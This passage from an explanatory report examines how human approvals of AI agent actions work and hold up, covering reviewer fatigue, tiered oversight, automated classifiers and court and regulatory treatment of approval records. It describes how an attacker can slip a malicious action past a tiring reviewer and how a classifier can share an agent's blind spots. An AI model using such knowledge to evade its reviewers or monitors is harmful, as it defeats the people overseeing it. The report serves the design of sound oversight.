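The first experiment also shows that people can read a suspicious name and still go ahead. Of the 96 people who had to retype the publisher's name, 31 installed the program, and 23 of those could afterward pick out "Miicr0s0ft" as the publisher. In pilot tests, people who read the name and went ahead often said they felt safe because they had antivirus software. Proof that Chen typed the payee's name would therefore be good evidence that Chen had read it, but much weaker evidence that Chen had asked whether it was the right payee.

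Longer waits can also reduce approvals without making people better at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones. In another of the experiments, an online game asked for access to the user's files. When Bravo-Lillo and colleagues increased the wait from five to ten seconds, the share of people who granted a dangerous request fell from 27% to 19%, but the share who granted a harmless one also fell, from 36% to 24%. The groups had fewer than 40 people each, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, more refusals after a company adds a long wait don't necessarily mean that people are reading more carefully.

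All the designs that worked took extra time. People got faster with practice, but dragging the mouse across the key text still added three or four seconds to each dialog. That delay is negligible for a $2,400,000 transfer, but if a coding agent required it for every command, users would soon switch the prompts off.

### Asking less often

A company that wants careful approvals therefore has to ask for fewer of them. Turan's simulation of a tiring reviewer, described earlier for a capacity of 25 reviews, also covered a lower and a higher capacity:

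| Reviews before the reviewer tires | Best share of actions to send for review | Dangerous actions that get through | The same, if every action goes to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, reviewing everything was worse than reviewing about two-thirds, though the exact shares depend on the fatigue that Turan assumed.

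Turan also simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among routine ones. A system that sent 88% of the routine actions to the reviewer let the malicious one through 40% of the time after 50 routine actions. A system that sent 26% kept the reviewer from tiring until the attacker had added about 100 routine actions, though a patient attacker eventually succeeded against both. An approval record should therefore include how many requests the person had already answered that day, because Chen's third approval of the morning deserves more trust than the ninetieth, especially if the same agent sent the other 89 requests.

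Somebody still has to decide which actions can do without a person. Ghanem proposes five questions: how much harm a mistake would do, how easily someone could undo it, whether there is time for a person to look, whether an independent check exists, and whether an attacker could influence the inputs. Applied to security work, they lead to tiers such as these:

| Action | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Ranking security alerts | The program alone |
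| Blocking a suspicious network address, with automatic expiry | The program, within limits that a person set |
| Adding AI-written login code to a product | A person approves each change |
| Changing the program's limits | Always a person |

The transfer belongs in the third tier because the loss would be large, the company might never get the money back, and there is time to examine the transfer.

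Ghanem also predicts that when there are many actions, letting the program act within limits and auditing a sample afterward will catch more mistakes than asking a person to approve each one. Nobody has tested this directly, but the falling catch rate of Anthropic's testers is consistent with the prediction. Auditing afterward is useful mainly for actions the company can still undo.

How well tiers work depends on how accurately the actions are sorted. Turan used a language model to score the 125 actions, most of them deliberately difficult. To stop every dangerous action, the system had to send the reviewer nearly all the safe ones too. The fixed rules that AWS recommends for sorting are harder to fool, but they miss dangers that nobody wrote a rule for.

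### When a program does the checking

An automated check may do the job better than a person. If the 89% catch rate and 0.4% false-alarm rate reported earlier both apply to the same version of Anthropic's classifier, its permission would have a likelihood ratio of about 9, close to that of the hypothetical Chen who caught 18 of 20. A company can also test a classifier on thousands of seeded commands in an afternoon.

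The classifier and the agent may share blind spots, particularly if they are built on similar models. Ghanem measures this by comparing the classifier's miss rate on the agent's own bad actions with its miss rate on bad actions from elsewhere. If a classifier missed 30% of the agent's bad actions but only 10% of seeded ones, a test on seeded commands would understate its miss rate on the agent's actions by a factor of three. A fixed rule, such as a list of permitted payees, doesn't share the model's blind spots, but the list checks only who is being paid.

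But if the classifier allows a command, no person has approved it. The company can show which version of the classifier ran, how it scored in tests, and who decided to rely on it. It can't produce a human sign-off for the command, and a customer's contract or a regulator may require one.

Adding a human approval click after the classifier runs would provide a sign-off but hardly any protection, since Anthropic's testers caught almost nothing that the classifier had missed. Logging the action as "approved by a human" would then be accurate, but it would encourage anyone relying on the log to trust the human check, which is the weaker of the two.

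Ghanem argues that people should keep three responsibilities: deciding what the system is supposed to do, answering for the results, and being able to stop it. None of these requires a person to approve each action. A finance director could instead sign a tested rule, similar to the standing grants described earlier, for routine invoices. The log should list payments made under that rule as checked by the software, so that "approved by jchen" refers only to payments that Chen had the time and information to examine.

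## How courts and regulators treat recorded approvals

If the $2,400,000 transfer ended up in court, the judge would apply whichever law governs the dispute rather than calculate a likelihood ratio. Different laws require different facts, so a record can satisfy one and fail another. In a contract dispute, it may be enough that the signature was Jordan Chen's own act. Rules on electronic records also require a link between the signature and the content. European law requires real human involvement in some decisions about people.

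### Whether the signature was the person's act

In the United States, the starting point is section 9 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that every state except New York has adopted. An electronic signature belongs to a person if it was "the act of the person". Anyone relying on the signature may prove this in any way, including by showing that a security procedure works. According to the drafters' comments, a stronger procedure carries more weight as evidence. A court can therefore accept the log line "approved by jchen" or find a passkey signature unconvincing.

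California's appeal courts have applied the rule in a series of employment cases. In each one, an employee sued, and the employer tried to move the case to private arbitration by producing an agreement with the employee's electronic signature. The courts usually proceed in three steps:

1. The employer produces a copy of the agreement.
2. The employee gives evidence that puts the signature in doubt.
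3. The employer must then prove that the signature is more likely than not to be genuine.

The second step requires very little evidence. The courts treat an employee's failure to remember signing electronically as some evidence that the employee didn't sign, because people can't recognize a typed name followed by the words "electronic signature" the way they can recognize their own handwriting.

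In *Ruiz v. Moss Bros. Auto Group* (2014), an agreement carried Ernesto Ruiz's name, a date and a time. The company's business manager declared that Ruiz had signed it, and later added that employees had to log in with a unique ID and password to sign such forms. The company lost because the manager never explained why only someone with Ruiz's login could have put his name there, which the court called a "critical gap" in the evidence.

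In the California Court of Appeal case *Espejo v. Southern California Permanente Medical Group* (2016), the employer relied on a systems consultant's account of how the doctor Jay Espejo would have signed electronically. The medical group gave each applicant a username and password by phone, and the applicant had to choose a new password before continuing. The system then asked the applicant to accept or decline each document and type a name, and it added the date, the time and the computer's network address. The court held that the signature was Espejo's because only someone with his login could have completed these steps.

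Espejo remembered signing his employment contract, but not the eight-page arbitration procedure that the system recorded him signing one minute later. He said he always reviewed documents before signing and wouldn't have signed that one so quickly. The one-minute gap is quite good evidence that he hadn't read it. But the appeal court had to decide only whether he had signed it, and it left his other objections to the trial court.

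In *Bannister v. Marinidence Opco* (2021), an employer relied on a login to prove that Maureen Bannister had signed an arbitration agreement, and lost. To open the employer's system, a new employee entered a name, a social security number, a company ID and a PIN. According to Seyfarth's *If The Signing's Not Real, Don't Count On Appeal* (2021), the PIN was the same for everybody. The other details were in the personnel files. Bannister said that the human resources manager had filled in the forms on a laptop without showing her the screen. Two employees declared that they had sat beside Bannister for 30 to 45 minutes while she completed the process herself, but according to LCW's *Employer Failed To Prove That Employee Signed Arbitration Agreement*, neither stated that they had seen her click "I accept". Emails also showed the manager completing other employees' forms remotely.

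Records from the same day can also undermine a signature. In the California Court of Appeal's *Garcia v. Stoneledge Furniture LLC* (2024), Isabel Garcia disputed her signature on an arbitration agreement and produced five other documents that she had signed on her first day at work. All five stated that she had entered her password, and four included a network address. The agreement had neither, and the name on it included a nickname that Garcia said she never used in signatures. The employer's witness described the system but couldn't explain how he knew that her login had produced this signature.

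The same problem can arise with a commercial signing service. In *Nampeera v. CMG Mortgage*, which the California Court of Appeal decided in June 2026, the employer relied on DocuSign's completion certificates and the unique ID that DocuSign gives each signed document. The two employees replied that the company's IT department had created their email accounts and passwords, so others could have opened the message and signed. The employer objected that there was no evidence anyone had done so, but the court held that the employer had to disprove the possibility.

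These rulings show only that such evidence can fail. In *Bannister*, *Garcia* and *Nampeera*, the trial judges had found the employers' evidence too weak, and appeal courts rarely overturn such findings. *Nampeera* is also unpublished, so lawyers generally can't cite it as precedent. The National Law Review's overview of four of the published cases notes that California's Supreme Court hasn't yet given conclusive guidance.

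The cases suggest that a valid signature on Chen's transfer should come with a witness who can explain how the company enrolled Chen's passkey, who could add or replace a key, and why the system can't record an approval by "jchen-controller" without a signature from that key. Espejo's employer won with only a password, so a passkey on Chen's own phone should be more than enough if the enrolment was sound. If an administrator could have enrolled a second key for Chen, the company would be in much the same position as Bannister's employer.

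### When nobody approved

A missing approval doesn't necessarily free a company from a contract. In an example from the uniform act's drafters, a computer orders goods when stock runs low, and its orders count as the acts of the person who programmed it to place them. The Arizona Legislature's *44-7009. Attribution and effect of electronic record and signature* puts this in the statute itself, attributing a signature to a person if the person or "the person's electronic agent" made it. The Arizona Legislature's *44-7014. Automated transaction contracts* adds that two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed what they did.

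If a company's AI agent orders $50,000 of equipment without the approval that company policy requires, the supplier may still be able to enforce the order, particularly if it had no reason to know of the policy. The approval record would then matter mostly inside the company, for example to show who disabled the approval step.

An approval prompt can also remove a person's right to cancel a transaction. Under section 10 of the uniform act, a person who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's electronic agent can sometimes cancel. A buyer who types 1,000 instead of 100 might do so by telling the seller promptly and returning the goods unused, but only if the seller's system gave the buyer no chance to prevent or correct the error. A confirmation screen gives the buyer that chance, so someone who clicks through it without looking loses this protection, though the ordinary law of mistake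 may still help.

### Whether the signature belongs to this content

Article 26 of the EU's eIDAS regulation, which governs electronic identification and signatures, sets requirements for an "advanced electronic signature". In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets rules in 21 CFR Part 11 for electronic records that its regulations require, such as drug batch records.

| | eIDAS, Article 26 | 21 CFR Part 11 |
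|---|---|---|
| Identity | The signature has a unique link to the signer and can identify them | The signature is unique to one person, whose identity the organization has verified |
| Control | The signer can, with a high level of confidence, keep sole control of the signing data | Without biometrics, signing takes two components, such as an ID and a password |
| Link to the content | Any later change to the signed data is detectable | Nobody can cut out, copy or transfer the signature by ordinary means to falsify a record |
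| Meaning | No requirement | The record shows the signer's printed name, the date and time, and what the signature means |

Article 26 is stricter than Part 11 on content. Chen's signature on the digest of the approval file would meet Article 26's rule on later changes. Part 11 covers falsification "by ordinary means", so a well-controlled database that ties each signature to its record may be enough. A drug company could meet the Part 11 rule with a system whose records an outsider would have to trust without being able to check them.

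Part 11 requires more in the fourth row. Whenever someone displays or prints the record, it must show what each signature means, which can be review, approval, responsibility or authorship. If an AI agent drafts the release record for a batch of medicine and two people sign it, one for "reviewed the test results" and the other for "approved the release", an inspector knows what to ask each of them. Chen signed under the single word "approved", which doesn't show whether Chen was supposed to check the bank account or only the budget. Even a specific label records only what the signer claimed to have done, so auditors want further evidence that the review took place.

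Under Part 11, the first signature in a continuous session needs both components, but later ones need only one, such as the password. This saves time but also makes it easier to give later signatures without thinking.

Under eIDAS, a signature that falls short of Article 26 can still count as evidence. Article 25 forbids courts to reject a signature merely because it is electronic or below the highest level, called a qualified signature. A qualified signature has the same legal effect as a handwritten one. It requires an approved signing device and a certificate from a supervised provider, which may hold the signing key on the signer's behalf. European law therefore accepts some operator-held keys, but only because the operator is audited and supervised, and the company that runs an ordinary approval tool isn't.

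### Who has to prove that a payment was authorized

Payment law distinguishes valid authentication from a payer's consent. Under Article 72 of the EU's second Payment Services Directive, if a customer denies having authorized a payment, the bank must prove that the payment was authenticated, accurately recorded and unaffected by a technical fault. Even then, the recorded use of a payment instrument is "not necessarily" sufficient to prove that the customer authorized the payment or acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. To show fraud or gross negligence, the bank needs supporting evidence.

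Suppose a consumer denies authorizing a payment of 900 euros, and the bank produces a log showing a correct PIN and a code dynamically linked to the amount and payee. Under Article 72, a judge may still find the log persuasive, but the bank can't treat it as conclusive proof. The customer might have lost the phone, or malware might have changed what the screen displayed.

Chen's company may not have this protection, because Article 61 of the directive lets a bank and a business customer agree that Article 72 won't apply. A company that signs such a contract might have to prove that its own approver did not approve.

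The rule for large business wires in the United States is often harsher on the customer. Under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, if a bank and its customer agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank follows it in good faith, a payment order generally counts as the customer's even if nobody there authorized it. The customer can avoid the loss by proving that the fraudster didn't get in through the customer's staff or through systems and information the customer controlled. Under this rule, the bank would need evidence about its procedure more than evidence about Chen.

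The EU plans to replace the directive's rules with a Payment Services Regulation. The Commission's 2023 proposal repeats the principle of Article 72 in Article 55, so a recorded use of a payment instrument would still not necessarily be enough to prove that the payer authorised the payment. Because the new rules won't apply before mid-2028, disputes about payments made now still fall under national laws based on Article 72.

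### Whether human involvement was real

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to certain decisions "based solely on automated processing". It covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing a loan. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorizes. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result.

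Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it may not apply if a person took part. This makes a recorded sign-off valuable to a company. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) warn in *Humanwashing* that a nominal reviewer can remove a decision from this protection while outsiders learn almost nothing about what the reviewer did. The rest of the GDPR still applies, but the person affected loses the specific right to have a human review the decision.

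In guidelines from 2018, Europe's data protection authorities said that human involvement has to be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. A name in the approval field doesn't show that the review met these standards.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar standard to Uber on 4 April 2023. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts after its systems pointed to fraud. A lower court had accepted Uber's claim that employees had reviewed the cases, but the appeal court found that the human involvement was not much more than a "purely symbolic act". Uber had not explained what qualifications and knowledge the employees had, and the court found too little evidence that a person had actually intervened. A complete list of who clicked and when would not have supplied the missing evidence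 about the quality of the review.

In its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. The process may therefore fall under Article 22 of the GDPR even when a loan officer makes the final decision, if the officer nearly always follows the score.

Under US law, the duty to involve a person can come from a contract. In a case against the health insurer Cigna, patients challenged an algorithm that compared the procedure on a claim with the diagnosis. ProPublica reported, according to Courthouse News, that one Cigna doctor could deny as many as 60,000 claims a month this way, at about 1.2 seconds each. At that speed, 60,000 denials would take 20 hours. Even with a doctor's name on every denial, a record of them would be strong evidence that the doctor had read none of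 the files.

According to Mondaq's *Federal court refuses to dismiss challenge to plan administrator's use of automated*, the court rejected Cigna's argument that its health plans gave it discretion to use an algorithm. The plans required a "medical director" to decide what was medically necessary. The *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) let part of the case continue. At that stage, a judge decides only whether the claims are plausible, so nobody has yet established what Cigna's doctors did. The parties were still gathering evidence in August, when they asked for more time in their *Joint Stipulation* (2026).

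Some legislatures now require human involvement in certain decisions. Since 1 July 2026, insurers in Arizona have had to involve a licensed physician before denying a claim as medically unnecessary, and may not rely on AI alone, according to ungovr's *Arizona*, a summary of the state's AI laws.

### What the EU AI Act requires people to do

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight, but only for high-risk systems. These include certain systems for hiring, credit scoring, policing and biometric identification. An agent that pays a company's suppliers would normally not count as high-risk.

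Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the organization using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

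Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that the human oversight required by the AI Act differs in kind from the human involvement usually read into the GDPR. In the GDPR sense, the system needs a person's approval, however routine that approval has become. Under the AI Act, a person must be able to step in while the system runs. Baum and Laux add that neither role is enough unless the person has the information and authority to carry it out. An organization could therefore require a signature on every decision and still fail Article 14 if the signers can't tell when the system is wrong.

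Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human approval before an organization acts on a remote biometric identification. If a camera system matches a passerby to a photograph on a watchlist, for example, the organization may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum authorities where it considers the requirement disproportionate.

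Article 12 covers the record. High-risk systems must be able to log events automatically. For biometric identification, the log must contain at least:

- the start and end of each use
- the database that the system searched
- the input data that led to a match
- the identity of the people who verified the result.

An auditor could use this log to check that two people confirmed a match and to run the comparison again. The required minimum doesn't include how long each person looked, what the screen displayed, or whether the second person had already seen the first one's answer. The last omission matters because Article 14 requires separate verification. The Act's preamble suggests that automatically logging the separate verifications could be enough. An organization that wants to prove the verifications were independent should also record that it hid the first answer from the second person.

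### Which duties apply in December 2026

The AI Act is the difficult case because its dates may have changed. As first passed, it applied Articles 12 and 14 to the high-risk uses listed above from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing these rules to 2 December 2027 at the latest. Companies have had to comply since August under the original timetable, but neither article binds anyone yet if the postponement took effect. Anyone relying on these duties would need to check the dates in the Act as amended.

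| Rule | Whom it covers | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, section 9 | Parties to electronic transactions in the states that adopted it | In force |
| eIDAS, Articles 25 and 26 | Electronic signatures in the EU | In force |
| 21 CFR Part 11 | Electronic records under FDA rules | In force |
| Payment Services Directive, Article 72 | Banks and their customers in the EU, unless a business has agreed otherwise | In force through national laws |
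| GDPR, Article 22 | Significant decisions about individuals | In force |
| AI Act, Articles 12 and 14 | High-risk AI systems | Depends on the postponement |

### Whether better records mainly shift the blame

All these records name a person, which worries critics of human oversight. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how people blame the nearest human operator for the failure of a system that the operator barely controlled. She compares the operator to the front of a car, which crumples to protect the driver, because the operator takes the blame and so protects the technology's reputation.

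One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel led the operators to believe it was closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. Early accounts stressed the operators' errors, though the panel had misled them.

The objection is serious in Chen's case. The company chose the agent, the 15-minute deadline and the number of requests Chen receives in a day, while Chen contributed only one tap. The signed receipt proves the tap beyond reasonable dispute but may not record any of the company's choices. Part 11 even requires written policies that hold people accountable for actions under their electronic signatures. Wilson and colleagues quote the researcher Ben Green, who argues that human oversight policies let government agencies adopt flawed algorithms and "shirk accountability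 for any harms that result".

Detailed records don't remove the problem, as a 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows. A self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. Video from inside the car showed that the safety driver had been looking down, and the car's data showed that its software had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the driver's distraction and listed Uber's poor safety assessment and weak supervision of its drivers among the contributing causes. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation.

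The records showed the company's part in the crash, but only the driver received a criminal penalty. Still, without the car's data, investigators would have had the video of a distracted driver and much less evidence about the software, which would probably have left the driver in a worse position.

This is the best reply to the objection, and it applies to approvals too. If the company keeps only "approved by jchen, 17:24", Chen can't prove that the card on the phone left out the change of bank account. If the record includes the card, the agent's stated reason and the 89 requests Chen had already answered that day, it supports Chen's account as well as the company's. The same record could also hurt Chen, for instance by showing a clear warning about a new payee. That would be fair if Chen had the time and authority to act on the warning.

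In several of these disputes, a weak record of human involvement counted against the organization. Uber lost in Amsterdam because it couldn't show that its employees had done a real review, and nobody sued the employees. Under Article 72, a bank that has only a log may have to bear the loss. A signature alone may not protect an organization, so it has a reason to keep evidence of how the review worked.

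That incentive is weaker inside a company. Chen's employer can dismiss Chen because of a signature without going to court, and the employer decides what the system records. A fair approval system would therefore give approvers their own copy of the record, including the conditions of each review. In the EU, Chen could ask the employer for the log entries under Article 15 of the GDPR, which gives people access to their personal data. However, the employer might withhold parts that reveal confidential information about others.
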